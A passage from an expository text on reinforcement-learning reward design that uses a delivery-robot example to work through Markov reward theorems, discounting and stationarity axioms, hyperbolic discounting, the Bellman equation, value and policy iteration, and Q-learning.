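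Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that the axiom is hard to interpret. In an appendix they give a clearer substitute, which they trace to Richard Meyer in 1976. Memorylessness plus indifference to swapping second halves has the same effect as additivity. For the trip with a halfway point, this indifference means the owner should find an even chance of fast-fast or slow-slow as good as an even chance of fast-slow or slow-fast. That requires 10 + x = 7 + 6, so x = 3.

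An owner with x = 5 prefers the gamble on the two uniform trips, which has an expected utility of 7.5, to the other gamble, which has 6.5. The best-fitting sum of rewards gives the four trips 9.5, 7.5, 6.5 and 4.5, each half a point away from her own utility. These values keep the trips in the right order, so a robot choosing among trips with certain outcomes would choose as she does. But the sum gives the two gambles equal value, so a robot offered both might take the one she likes less. This matters for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that its results may be inadequate unless the preferences behind the behaviour are known to be additive.

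Additivity also makes the interview easier. The utility of the second half of a trip is the utility of the whole trip minus that of the first half, so the owner can value the second half without imagining a robot that appears halfway. Her preferences among lotteries that start at the depot therefore determine her preferences among all other lotteries.

The strictest condition on the ladder is path-obliviousness, under which only the first and last states of a trajectory matter. The utility is then a difference of potentials:

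u(τ) = φ(s′) − φ(s)

where s and s′ are the states in which τ starts and ends, and φ gives each state a number. (The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from some one state.) All four trips in the table would have to be equally good. The delivery robot's owner does not satisfy this condition either, but a chess player who cares only about winning does. Each move can have a reward equal to the change in φ, and going round in a circle earns nothing.

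### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues reach a similar result through one axiom that covers plain and discounted sums together. They begin by observing that preferences over lotteries can express how much better one thing is than another, without any numbers for utility. Suppose someone prefers A to B by α times as much as she prefers C to D. In utilities,

u(A) − u(B) = α (u(C) − u(D))

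Moving the negative terms across and dividing by 1 + α turns each side into the utility of a lottery:

[1/(1+α)] u(A) + [α/(1+α)] u(D) = [1/(1+α)] u(B) + [α/(1+α)] u(C)

Someone with this preference is therefore indifferent between a gamble on A and D and a gamble on B and C, both at odds of 1 to α.

Now let the two comparisons be between the same two futures, with and without a transition t in front. The claim that t·A is preferred to t·B by γ(t) times as much as A is preferred to B becomes

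[1/(1+γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] B is exactly as good as [1/(1+γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] A

This condition is called temporal γ-indifference. It must hold for every transition t and all A and B, with a γ(t) between 0 and 1 that may depend on the transition but not on the futures.

Their Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy the four basic axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that

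u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where h now stands for what comes after t. One direction takes a single line. Let B be the empty history, whose utility is 0, and the axiom reduces to the formula with r(t) = u(t). The reward is unique apart from its unit.

If γ(t) is always 1, the axiom is equivalent to additivity. If γ(t) may exceed 1, it is equivalent to memorylessness. Bowling and colleagues state this equivalence for all γ(t) of 0 or more, but their proof takes γ(t) to be positive, and the equivalence fails at 0. A transition with γ(t) = 0 makes all futures equally good, while memorylessness requires their ranking to be preserved. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, closed this gap by restating memorylessness so that each event must either preserve the ranking of futures or make them all equally good. An event of the second kind is "terminal". They also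 showed that the same recursion holds without continuity, so it can represent the preferences of an owner who will accept no risk of an injury for any gain in speed. Her rewards are then lists of numbers in order of priority, and her multipliers are matrices.

Requiring a single constant γ, as is usual in practice, restricts the utility further. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) both give versions of the axiom for this case. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) shows how harmless-looking preferences can violate it. In its example, someone walks forever beside a cliff on a low path (utility 100), a middle path (0) or a high path (50), and may jump down but not climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to several walks that change paths. No constant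 discount below 1 fits all these utilities with one state per path. At γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the other walks give the low path a utility of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

### From histories to policies

The theorem concerns lotteries over finite histories, but a designer wants to compare policies, which may run forever. Bowling and colleagues explicitly assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, for every n from some N onwards, the designer weakly prefers the histories it produces in the first n steps. They compare rewards in the same way: one policy does at least as well as another if its expected discounted total over the first n steps is at least as high for every n from some N onwards. The reward hypothesis holds for a goal if the two comparisons always agree.

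In the delivery robot example with b = 20, comparing the policies too early gives the wrong answer. Crossing the ice has an expected total of 3 from the first step onward. The road's expected total falls from −1 to −5 over the first five steps, then rises to 4 on delivery at the sixth. It stays above the ice's total from then on, so the road is the better policy.

Sometimes neither of two policies ever takes a permanent lead in total reward. Suppose one policy earns 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and another earns 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. The running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, so the lead changes at every step. Neither policy then counts as at least as good as the other, even though the designer can rank every pair of lotteries over finite histories. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh avoid such cases by assuming that the totals converge. Bowling and colleagues' approach covers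 more cases, because a policy with a higher average reward per step eventually takes a permanent lead even if the totals grow without limit. Their assumption also makes two policies equally good if they differ only in situations that never arise. Abel and colleagues' examples of tasks that no Markov reward can express violate either this assumption or the new axiom.

Pitis objects to using trajectories as the starting point. A trajectory in which the robot crossed the ice safely is a good outcome of what may have been a reckless choice, and it is unclear whether the designer should judge what happened or what could have happened. He instead has the designer rank prospects, each a starting state together with a policy, with all the chance events still to come. His central condition, dynamic consistency, requires that her preference between two plans for later be the same before and after the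 agent takes its next action. He admits that prospects are hard to rank in practice, because an agent only chooses among policies from its current state. Comparing prospects across states therefore requires a hypothetical choice from behind a "veil of ignorance".

Trajectories seem better for an interview because people can picture them. If the owner cares about recklessness, she can include the risk the robot took in her description of the outcome. Pitis arrives at nearly the same formula, a reward plus a multiplier times the expected value of the next state, except that his multiplier may exceed 1 as long as there is discounting in the long run. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) still starts from his result. Ranking such different objects leads to the same recursion, which is some evidence that the form does not depend on the details of either set-up.

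### At least one of two parcels

Many ordinary goals fail the test. Suppose a customer needs a spare part, and the supplier has sent two of them, in parcels A and B, in case one goes astray. The designer wants the robot to deliver at least one. Her utilities are

u(A) = u(B) = u(A and B) = 1, and u(neither) = 0

The single deliveries fix the rewards at r(A) = r(B) = 1, so a sum gives 2 for delivering both. Rescaling does not help, because a sum could match her utilities only if r(A) + r(B) = r(A) = r(B), which requires both rewards to be zero.

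The error changes what the robot does. Suppose it can either deliver one parcel for certain or take a gamble with a 60% chance of delivering both and a 40% chance of delivering neither. A robot that maximises the sum takes the gamble, because the expected sum is 1.2 rather than 1, and the customer is left without the part four times in ten. The robot would choose the gamble whenever the chance of delivering both is above one half.

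A discount that varies between transitions can represent these preferences if the task ends with the first delivery. The theorem's formula gives u(A·B) = 1 + γ(A) × 1, which must equal 1, so γ(A) = 0, making the first delivery a terminal event. But suppose the robot must still get home, and a breakdown at any time lowers the utility by 1. Delivering A and then breaking down should have utility 0. The formula gives 1 + γ(A) × (−1), so γ(A) must be 1. The discount cannot be both 0 and 1, so no Markov reward on these states represents the designer's preferences.

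If a designer leaves the states as they are, she has to choose between two mistakes. With γ(A) = 1, a robot that has delivered A will risk the ice for B, a part nobody needs, because a 0.8 chance of gaining a point outweighs a 0.2 chance of losing one. With γ(A) = 0, a robot that has delivered A has no reason to avoid breaking down on the way home.

The opposite pattern also can't be split into a sum of rewards. If the parcels hold a left and a right shoe, each is worthless alone and the pair is worth 1. Both rewards are 0, so the sum gives u(A·B) = 0 + γ(A) × 0 = 0 instead of 1, whatever the discount. Economists call the spare parts substitutes and the shoes complements. Pitis notes that older theories of discounted utility, designed for streams of income or consumption, excluded some complementarities over time by assumption.

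Both goals can be expressed as sums of rewards if the state records what has already arrived. For the spare-part designer, the state only needs to record whether a parcel has been delivered. The reward for a delivery can then be 1 if no parcel has been delivered before and 0 otherwise. Haskell derives the smallest such record in general by merging histories that end in the same physical state and that the decision-maker treats alike no matter what follows.

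### A question for the designer

Nobody can check an axiom for every pair of futures, but temporal γ-indifference translates into a question that a designer can answer. For γ(t) = 1, Bowling and colleagues consider two futures that each have an even chance of happening, and ask whether it matters which one an event t comes before. Someone whose utility is a plain sum should be indifferent, even if one future is much better than the other, because the event has the same chance of happening either way.

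Let the event be a one-minute stop at a level crossing, and let the futures be a delivery to a waiting customer and an empty drive home. If the robot's owner does not care which of them the stop delays, her answer fits a plain sum. She may well reply that the stop should come before the drive home, where it keeps nobody waiting. To find her multiplier, offer her these gambles:

- with probability p, the stop and then the delivery; otherwise the drive home without a stop;
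- with probability p, the stop and then the drive home; otherwise the delivery without a stop.

At even odds she prefers the second gamble. Raising p makes a delivery more likely in the first and less likely in the second, until at some p she is indifferent. Her multiplier for the stop is then

γ = (1 − p) / p

An answer of 0.6 implies a multiplier of about 0.67. Small errors compound if the event recurs. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers the multiplier from 1 to about 0.96, and fifty stops at 0.96 each reduce everything after them to about 13% of its value. It is safer to ask about one long delay and calculate the multiplier for a minute from the answer.

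One answer gives a multiplier but does not test the axiom. To test it, the owner must answer again for the same event with a different pair of futures, and should give the same p. The spare-part designer fails this test. Suppose the event is the delivery of A, and the futures are delivering B and delivering nothing. At even odds, she chooses between a gamble that delivers both parcels or neither and an option that always delivers exactly one. She prefers exactly one at every p below 1, which implies γ(A) = 0. If the futures are instead getting home safely and breaking down, she is indifferent at p = 0.5, which implies γ(A) = 1.

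A designer who skips this second round may never find out. Bowling and colleagues describe an algorithm that builds rewards and discounts from a preference relation, and the number of comparisons it needs to sort the outcomes grows only a little faster than the number of transitions. It uses break-even chances to find the utility of each transition and of the same transition twice in a row. Since u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t) r(t), the discount follows from

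γ(t) = u(t·t) / u(t) − 1

as long as u(t) is not zero. If one delivery is worth 10 and two in a row are worth 19, γ is 0.9. But the algorithm takes the axioms for granted. For the spare-part designer, two deliveries are worth the same as one, so it would return γ = 0 without ever comparing a breakdown after a delivery with a safe return. The pairs most worth asking about are those in which the event makes a later success unnecessary or is useless without it.

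One clear inconsistency shows that some reward in the list will be wrong in some trajectory, but consistent answers don't prove that the axiom holds, because the next pair might violate it.

### Reward as a notation

Abel and Ho compare a reward function to the syntax of a language, a set of marks with rules for combining them, to argue that rewards get their meaning from preferences. In this comparison, the Markov Reward Theorem describes what the notation can express. For example, "at least one parcel" has a clear meaning, but rewards on the robot's original states cannot express it.

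Two different reward functions can also encode the same preferences. Abel and Ho's example is reward shaping, in which a designer adds intermediate rewards to encourage progress. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that these additions are guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if they are differences of potentials. If a runner rewards herself for beating yesterday's time but doesn't penalise herself for falling behind it, her best plan is to keep slowing down and speeding up again.

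Suppose the delivery robot's owner adds a reward of 3 for reaching the third point on the road and subtracts 3 when the robot leaves it. The road's return is still 4, and the robot chooses as before. If she forgot the subtraction and the robot could turn back, it would gain 1 every time it left and returned, because the two steps subtract only 2.

This is consistent with the theorem, in which the reward is unique apart from its unit, because the theorem's preferences also rank unfinished trips. A robot that stops for good at the third point has a return of −3 under the original rewards and 0 under the shaped ones, so the two sets of rewards differ in how bad they make it to be stranded there. An owner who only compares finished trips can treat the two sets as the same.

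Abel and Ho leave open whether a designer should start with the notation or with its meaning. Reinforcement learning has mostly started with the notation, rewards, and they suggest that the field arguably chose its rule for combining rewards because it makes values easy to compute. That is a good reason to use a notation, but it isn't evidence that people's goals are additive. A designer who starts by giving a robot one point per parcel has already assumed that the second spare part is worth as much as the first.

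## Choosing the horizon and the discount

After setting the reward for each step, a designer still has to decide how many steps count and how much weight the later ones get. The answer may seem obvious for a single trip, but a robot that will carry parcels for years has no natural last step. Each way of scoring its work implies a different view of how to value earlier and later rewards.

### Four ways to add up rewards

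The simplest rule counts rewards only for a fixed number of steps, which keeps the total finite as long as each reward is finite. Nothing after the deadline matters. With a limit of five steps, the delivery robot cannot finish the road, so setting out on it earns −5, and the ice is better whenever the breakage penalty is below 60. Without a limit, that threshold is 15. The higher threshold is right if the parcel is worthless after five steps, but not if the designer chose the limit only to keep her simulations short. The limit also makes the best action depend on how many steps remain, so the state must include that number.

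A second rule counts the reward at every step equally until the process reaches a final state. The robot's scores of 4 and 3 are totals of this kind, and language-model training usually omits the discount too. Under this rule, the timing of a reward doesn't matter unless the rewards themselves penalize delay, as the robot's penalty for each step does. With bounded rewards, a policy has a finite total if the expected number of steps to the end is finite. But some policies can keep earning points by putting off the end, as the robot could by going back and forth over the badly shaped bonus on the road. The total is then infinite, which is more than any delivery can earn.

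If rewards are discounted by a factor γ < 1 per step and none is larger than R in size, the total cannot exceed R/(1 − γ), even if the process never ends. If rewards grow by a factor g per step, the total is finite only if γg is below 1, so at γ = 0.99, growth of 2% per step is too much. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) describes this condition as impatience dominating growth. A designer who discounts also wants gains sooner and losses later, all else being equal.

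The last rule uses the long-run average reward per step. With bounded rewards, this average is finite whenever it converges. Suppose a new parcel is always waiting at the depot, and a spare robot takes over after each breakage. The robot earns an average of 7 − 0.2b points per step on the ice and 4 points every six steps, or about 0.67 per step, on the road. With b = 20, the ice is now better, at 3 points per step compared with 0.67, and the break-even breakage cost is about 31.7. Saving five steps is worth more than 5 points because the robot can use them for further deliveries.

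However, a one-off loss does not affect a long-run average. A designer who judges by the average alone would accept losing a hundred robots in the first week for a permanent gain of 0.001 points per step. If two policies have the same average, Bowling and colleagues compare their bias, which is the expected total of the differences between each reward and the average. One extra breakage at the start, with everything else the same, lowers a policy's bias by 20 points.

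The transition-dependent discounts of Bowling and colleagues cover all these cases. Discounts of 1 give the total or average reward, a constant below 1 gives the usual discounted sum, and a discount of 0 ends an episode.

### What stationarity implies

Many sets of declining weights would keep a sum finite, so using a constant γ needs a separate justification. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the discounted formula in 1937, and *Choquet expected utility across time* (2019) notes that the axioms for it came later. Koopmans gave them in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), and the central one is stationarity.

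Let x and y be endless streams of outcomes, one per period, and let αx be the stream that starts with outcome α and continues with x one period later. Stationarity requires, for every α, that

αx is at least as good as αy exactly when x is at least as good as y.

Memorylessness applies the same idea to trajectories and lotteries. If the owner prefers one parcel now to two a step later, she must also prefer one parcel at step 30 to two at step 31, provided everything before step 30 is the same.

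In artificial intelligence the argument is familiar from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which presents plain and discounted sums of rewards as the consequence of stationarity. Stationarity alone does not take us that far. If preferences are also complete, transitive and continuous enough to have a utility U, it yields

U(αx) = V(α, U(x))

where V increases with U(x). The reason is that two equally good futures must stay equally good when the same α precedes both, so the future can affect the total only through its own utility. Economists call such a utility recursive. Becker and Boyd (2002), in *Recursive Utility*, explain its appeal: impatience can depend on the path of consumption, whereas under a constant discount the most patient household in a standard growth model eventually owns all the capital.

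A discounted sum is only one kind of recursive utility. Suppose a rush day is worth 5 points to the robot's owner and halves the weight of everything after it. A normal day is worth 4 and an idle day 0, and each multiplies what follows by 0.9. These preferences satisfy stationarity, because a positive multiplier never changes the order of two futures. Now compare "rush, idle" with "normal, idle" as the first two days:

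| What follows the first two days | Rush, idle | Normal, idle |
|---|---|---|
| Idle for ever (worth 0) | 5 | 4 |
| Rush for ever (worth 10) | 9.5 | 12.1 |

In a discounted sum, what comes later cannot change which of two starts of equal length is better, because a shared continuation adds the same amount to both totals.

The missing premise therefore rules this pattern out. Bleichrodt and colleagues call it initial-tradeoff independence. For all outcomes α, β, γ′ and δ and all streams x and y,

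αβx is at least as good as γ′δx exactly when αβy is at least as good as γ′δy.

*Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* (Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden, 2009) calls essentially the same condition "Independent Present" and notes that Koopmans must add it to derive a more specific form than the recursive one.

Under both conditions, the utility is a sum f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, with one function for each period. Stationarity then implies that f₂(x₁) + f₃(x₂) + … ranks all streams in the same order. Two such sums that give the same ranking can differ only in scale and by an added constant, so each function is the same multiple γ of the one before it, apart from constants.

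Koopmans never specified which streams his axioms covered, and the axioms implied, unintentionally, that utility is bounded. Bleichrodt and colleagues repaired the theorem. In their version, a discounted sum with 0 < γ < 1 represents preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy stationarity, initial-tradeoff independence and some background conditions. Preferences must be complete, transitive and suitably continuous, and the first period must sometimes matter. Every stream must be as good as some constant stream, and a sufficiently remote future must have little effect.

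These results concern streams without chance. Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, added gambles. He assumed stationarity, a continuous von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and a ranking of future gambles that does not depend on the past. The result is

U(αx) = v(α) + B(α) U(x), with B(α) between 0 and 1.

This is the recursion of the Markov Reward Theorem, applied to infinite streams. To make B constant, Epstein had to assume that the ranking of gambles over the first two periods does not depend on anything later. Assuming this for the first period alone would still allow B to vary with v.

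The owner can check whether she meets the extra condition by planning two days of work and then imagining different weeks after them. If her preferred plan for the two days changes with the week she imagines, a constant discount does not fit her preferences, at least with her current set of states.

The condition is more controversial when the periods are generations of people. Suppose the present generation is better off than all later ones and could sacrifice some of its own welfare to give each of them the same gain, while still remaining better off than they are. Asheim and colleagues find it hard to deny that this sacrifice is no worse than doing nothing, and they prove that Independent Present conflicts with that judgement in Koopmans's framework. But HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* observes that without discounting, a planner who gives every generation equal weight could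 justify ruining one generation for tiny gains to all the others.

### γ as part of the goal

The robot's owner may regard γ as a technical setting, but it can change the route. With b = 20 and γ = 1, the road wins by 4 to 3. At γ = 0.9 the ice is still worth 3, because its only reward comes at step 0. The road is now worth

−(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) + 0.9⁵ × 9 ≈ 1.22

so the robot takes the ice. The switch comes at a γ of about 0.969. In other words, the discount has raised the price of a breakage at which the owner would choose the road:

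| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Value of the road | Break-even breakage cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.22 | 28.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.66 | 16.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3.97 | 15.2 |
| 1 | no limit | 4 | 15 |

Suppose an owner chooses b = 20 based on her answers to questions about break-even chances, and a colleague later sets γ to 0.9. The robot's choices will then conflict with her answers, because the penalty on each step already accounts for delay and the discount penalizes it again.

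Discounting also shrinks the penalty for delayed harm. At γ = 0.9, a breakage 50 steps away lowers the discounted return by about 0.1 points, a tenth of the penalty for a single step. A robot with this objective would save one step now by doing something certain to wreck it 50 steps later. At γ = 0.99, the same breakage lowers the return by about 12 points.

Because γ applies per step, its meaning depends on the length of a step. Suppose an engineer makes the robot decide every ten seconds instead of every minute. To keep a discount of 0.9 per minute, she must raise γ to about 0.983. If she leaves it at 0.9, a reward one minute away counts for only about 53% as much as an immediate one. When γ is close to 1, even small changes to it can have large effects. Pitis notes that moving γ from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a constant endless reward by more than 10%.

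### Discounting as a chance of ending

One interpretation of γ makes it easier to choose a number. Suppose that after every step the process continues with probability γ and otherwise ends, with no further gains or losses. The robot is still running at step t with probability γ^t, so the expected plain sum is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

which is the discounted sum. The expected number of steps is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). This gives the rough horizons in the table: 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. They are not cut-offs. The steps inside the horizon carry a little under two thirds of the total weight, and the rest lies beyond it.

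For the owner, γ = 0.9 would mean a one-in-ten chance after each step that the customer cancels and the robot is collected free of charge. Discounting describes that risk accurately, but not the risk of a breakage, which subtracts 20. With a 10% risk of breaking after each of the first five steps, the road would be worth about −7 instead of 1.22.

The interpretation also requires the chance of ending to be the same in every state, whatever the robot does. A risk that differs between routes belongs in the transition probabilities, where the robot can try to reduce it. A designer who puts the risk there should not also count it in γ.

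### Discounts that vary

Pitis's walk along a cliff, where the low, middle and high paths are worth 100, 0 and 50, shows why a single γ can fail. Going down to the low path as quickly as possible is worth 80 from the middle path and 70 from the high one, and waiting one step first reduces these figures to 70 and 60. With a constant γ, a step along the middle path must then have a reward of 70 − 80γ, and a step along the high path 60 − 70γ. The first exceeds the second by 10(1 − γ). At any γ below 1, staying in the middle for ever therefore comes out better than staying high, although the designer ranks them the other way round. (At γ = 0.9 it is the high path, not the low one, that comes out at −30, against −20 for the middle. The low path keeps its 100.)

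Discounts that depend on the transition solve the problem. Pitis fits all the utilities with a discount of 0.5 for a step along the high path, 0.875 for a step along the middle path and 0.9 elsewhere. The original utilities satisfy his axioms, so the problem came from requiring a constant discount.

He also proves that, for any γ below 1, there are rewards under which the truly best policy is optimal and has its true utility. The rewards just calculated are of this kind. This guarantee is of limited help because an agent may never find the best policy. At γ = 0.9, a walker on the high path that has not discovered the low one would rather move down to the middle and stay there, for −20, than stay high for −30. It would give up a walk worth 50 for one worth −2 under Pitis's multipliers.

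To illustrate a multiplier above 1, Pitis raises the one for the high path to 1.2 and supposes that the walker slips to the middle path half the time, then heads down. The utility of trying to stay high satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2 (0.5U + 0.5 × 80)

which gives U = 182.5, even though a walker that never slipped would collect an infinite total. Epstein's theorem excludes such multipliers because it covers every possible stream. Pitis replies that a designer has no need to rank impossible sequences, such as a chess game in which White's first move repeats for ever. His reply seems right for a designer who knows which transitions can occur, but a robot sent somewhere new may meet a sequence she had thought impossible.

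Discounts can also vary simply because steps take different amounts of time. If crossing a bridge takes five minutes and the model treats it as one step, a designer who discounts by γ per minute should discount that step by γ⁵. *AdaGamma* (2026) concerns state-dependent discounts, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) combines general discounting with sensitivity to risk.

### Preferences that reverse as time passes

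Some people mind a delay less when it is further in the future. Hyperbolic discounting models this with weights such as 1/(1 + t) for a reward t steps away. Ten points now are worth 10, and 15 points one step later are worth 7.5, so the person prefers the 10. If both rewards come ten steps later, the 10 points at step 10 are worth 10/11, or about 0.91, and the 15 points at step 11 are worth 15/12, or 1.25, so the person prefers the 15.

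A robot that measures t from the present moment would plan to wait for the 15, then take the 10 when step 10 arrived. It might waste resources preparing for the 15. Under a constant discount, the robot compares 10 with 15γ no matter how far away the rewards are, so it always waits if γ is above 2/3 and always takes the 10 if γ is lower.

The reversal occurs only if t restarts from zero when the robot reconsiders its choice. If t always counts from the same starting date, the weights at step 10 are still 1/11 and 1/12, and the robot waits as planned. Such preferences violate stationarity but are consistent over time, provided the state includes the date.

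The survival interpretation can justify exactly these weights. Suppose the owner does not know the chance γ of continuing after each step and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Her expected chance of reaching step t is the average of γ^t over that range, which is 1/(1 + t). But if the robot is still running at step 10, she has learned that γ is probably high. Her chance of reaching step 11 is then 11/12, so the reward of 15 is worth 13.75 and she still prefers to wait. The weights may therefore reflect uncertainty about the world rather than changing preferences, and an agent that learns from having survived would not reverse its plan.

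Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical condition empirically, because its violations led economists to propose hyperbolic models. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a person who would wait an extra day for $110 instead of $100, but only when both payments are months away. A constant γ may therefore misdescribe human choices, which matters to anyone who infers a reward from them. But these violations don't imply that a designer should build such reversals into an agent. Bowling and colleagues argue that what serves a goal after some history should not change merely because that history has become certain. An owner who notices a reversal in her answers can decide which answer she stands by.

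### A discount chosen for learning

Pitis observes that researchers have mostly had practical reasons for using constant discounting in reinforcement learning. A lower γ can help an agent learn when data are scarce because it reduces the influence of noisy estimates of distant rewards, though it also introduces a systematic bias towards the near future. Researchers call this use of a lower γ discount regularization.

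Training with a lower discount factor is legitimate as long as nobody mistakes that factor for part of the goal. Suppose the owner believes in γ = 1 but trains the robot at γ = 0.9. With little data, the robot may do better than one trained at γ = 1 because its estimates are steadier. But even with unlimited data, it will still choose the ice at b = 20 and score 3 instead of 4 by the owner's standard.

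The owner should therefore record two discounts, one that reflects her preferences and one that helps the robot learn, and use the first to compare finished policies. To tell which kind a given γ is, she can ask whether she would still want it if the robot knew every probability and had unlimited computing power to find the best policy. If she would then raise it to 1, it was only an aid to learning.

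## Averaging over random transitions and finding the best policy

Once the owner has fixed the rewards and the discount, we can find the best policy by working out what each policy can lead to, averaging the returns, and picking the policy with the highest average. Whether she should want the highest average is a separate question. The original delivery problem is too simple to show how this works, because the robot makes only one choice, at the depot. Suppose the ice has changed, so that a crossing now ends in a delivery with probability 0.6, slides the robot back to the depot with probability 0.3, and breaks it with probability 0.1. The penalty for a breakage is 20, there is no discount, and taking the road is a single action with a reward of 4. The rewards on the ice are 9 for a delivery, −1 for a slide and −21 for a breakage.

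### The probability of a trajectory

A policy and the transition probabilities together give every trajectory a probability:

P(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here p(s₀) is the chance of starting in state s₀, which is 1 for the depot. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin whenever it is at the depot to decide whether to take the ice. The trajectory in which it tries the ice, slides back, tries again and delivers has probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.045. If the robot always takes the ice, the two factors of 0.5 become 1 and the probability rises to 0.18. Changing the policy changes only the π factors, because the 0.3 and 0.6 are transition probabilities that depend on the ice.

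If R(τ) is the return of a trajectory, the expected return is

J(π) = Σ P(τ) R(τ)

Always taking the ice can produce infinitely many trajectories, because the robot may slide back any number of times. A delivery on the nth crossing has probability 0.3ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.6 and a return of 10 − n. A breakage on the nth crossing has probability 0.3ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.1 and a return of −20 − n. Adding up the probabilities gives a delivery six times in seven, a breakage one time in seven, and an average of 10/7 crossings. The expected return is therefore

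(6/7) × 10 − (1/7) × 20 − 10/7 = 30/7 ≈ 4.29

which is slightly better than the road.

### The Bellman equation

There is a shorter way to get the same number. Let V(s) be the value of state s under a policy, G the return from s, and G′ the return from the next state s′ onwards. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Additivity separates the first reward from the rest, so G = r₀ + γG′. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so V(s) = E[r₀] + γE[G′].
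2. Iterated expectation allows us to average G′ in two stages, first over everything that can happen after s′, and then over the possible s′.
3. By the Markov property, what happens after s′ does not depend on how the robot got there. The first-stage average is therefore V(s′).

Putting these together gives

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. For a robot that always takes the ice, the immediate reward averages 0.6 × 9 − 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 21 = 3, and the robot is back at the depot with probability 0.3. So V = 3 + 0.3V, and V = 30/7. One equation with one unknown has replaced an infinite list of trajectories.

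The second step relies on a property specific to averages. The median return, for example, cannot be calculated from the medians of the later returns. The third step depends on the designer's earlier choices. It would fail if the reward for a delivery depended on what the robot had already delivered and the state did not record this.

Solving the equation does not test those choices, so a planner gives no warning if the designer has rewarded delivering a second spare part that nobody needs.

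### Why the current state is enough

To find the best policy, replace the average over the policy's actions with a maximum:

V*(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)]

A policy that depends on the whole past, such as trying the ice once and taking the road if the robot slides back, can't have a higher expected return than the best policy that depends only on the current state. Rewards already collected are fixed, and the chances and rewards ahead depend on the past only through the current state. A continuation that is best after one past is therefore best after every other past that ends in the same state, so using it after all of them never lowers the expected return.

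Randomising doesn't help either, since an average of several actions' values cannot exceed the largest of them. With finitely many states and actions and a discount below 1, at least one best policy therefore picks a fixed action in each state. The same holds here without a discount, because every trip eventually ends. Trying the ice once and then taking the road scores 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.2, which is more than taking the road from the start but less than always taking the ice.

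Value iteration, Bellman's method, starts with a guess for every state and repeatedly puts the current guesses into the right-hand side of the equation. Starting from 0, the depot's value develops like this:

| Sweep | Road | Ice | New value | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 + 0.3 × 0 = 3 | 4 | road |
| 2 | 4 | 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.2 | 4.2 | ice |
| 3 | 4 | 3 + 0.3 × 4.2 = 4.26 | 4.26 | ice |
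| 4 | 4 | 3 + 0.3 × 4.26 = 4.278 | 4.278 | ice |
| limit | 4 | 30/7 ≈ 4.286 | 30/7 | ice |

The best action changes after the first sweep because that sweep uses a value of 0 for returning to the depot, even though the robot can still take the road from there, which is worth 4. The nth sweep gives the best score for a robot that can act at most n times, so stopping early has the same effect as setting a short deadline.

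After the first sweep, each sweep multiplies the remaining error by 0.3, because that is the chance of still being at the depot. With a discount, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, cutting the error to a hundredth of its size may take about 460 sweeps.

Howard's method, policy iteration, evaluates one complete policy at a time. If the first policy is to take the road, the depot is worth 4. Taking the ice once and the road after that is worth 4.2, so the method switches to the ice. Always taking the ice is worth 30/7, and the road would not improve on this, so the method stops. Policy iteration ends after a finite number of rounds, but each round requires solving the equations for a whole policy.

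### Learning from experience

This assumes that the owner knows the probabilities, and small errors in them can matter. If the chance of a slide stays at 30%, the ice and the road are equally good when the chance of a breakage is about 10.7%, which is close to the true figure of 10%.

The most direct remedy is to send the robot out many times and average the returns, but the average approaches the policy's value slowly. Returns on the ice have a standard deviation of about 10.5 points, so an average over 100 trips has a typical error of about one point, while the gap between the two routes is only 0.29. Reducing the error to a tenth of a point takes about 11,000 trips, and the robot breaks on one in seven of them. The owner would do better to run those trips in a simulator, if she has one she trusts, or to accept the road and lose 0.29 points per trip.

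Q-learning updates its estimates after every step instead of waiting for the end of a trip. It stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After a transition to s′ with reward r, the update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

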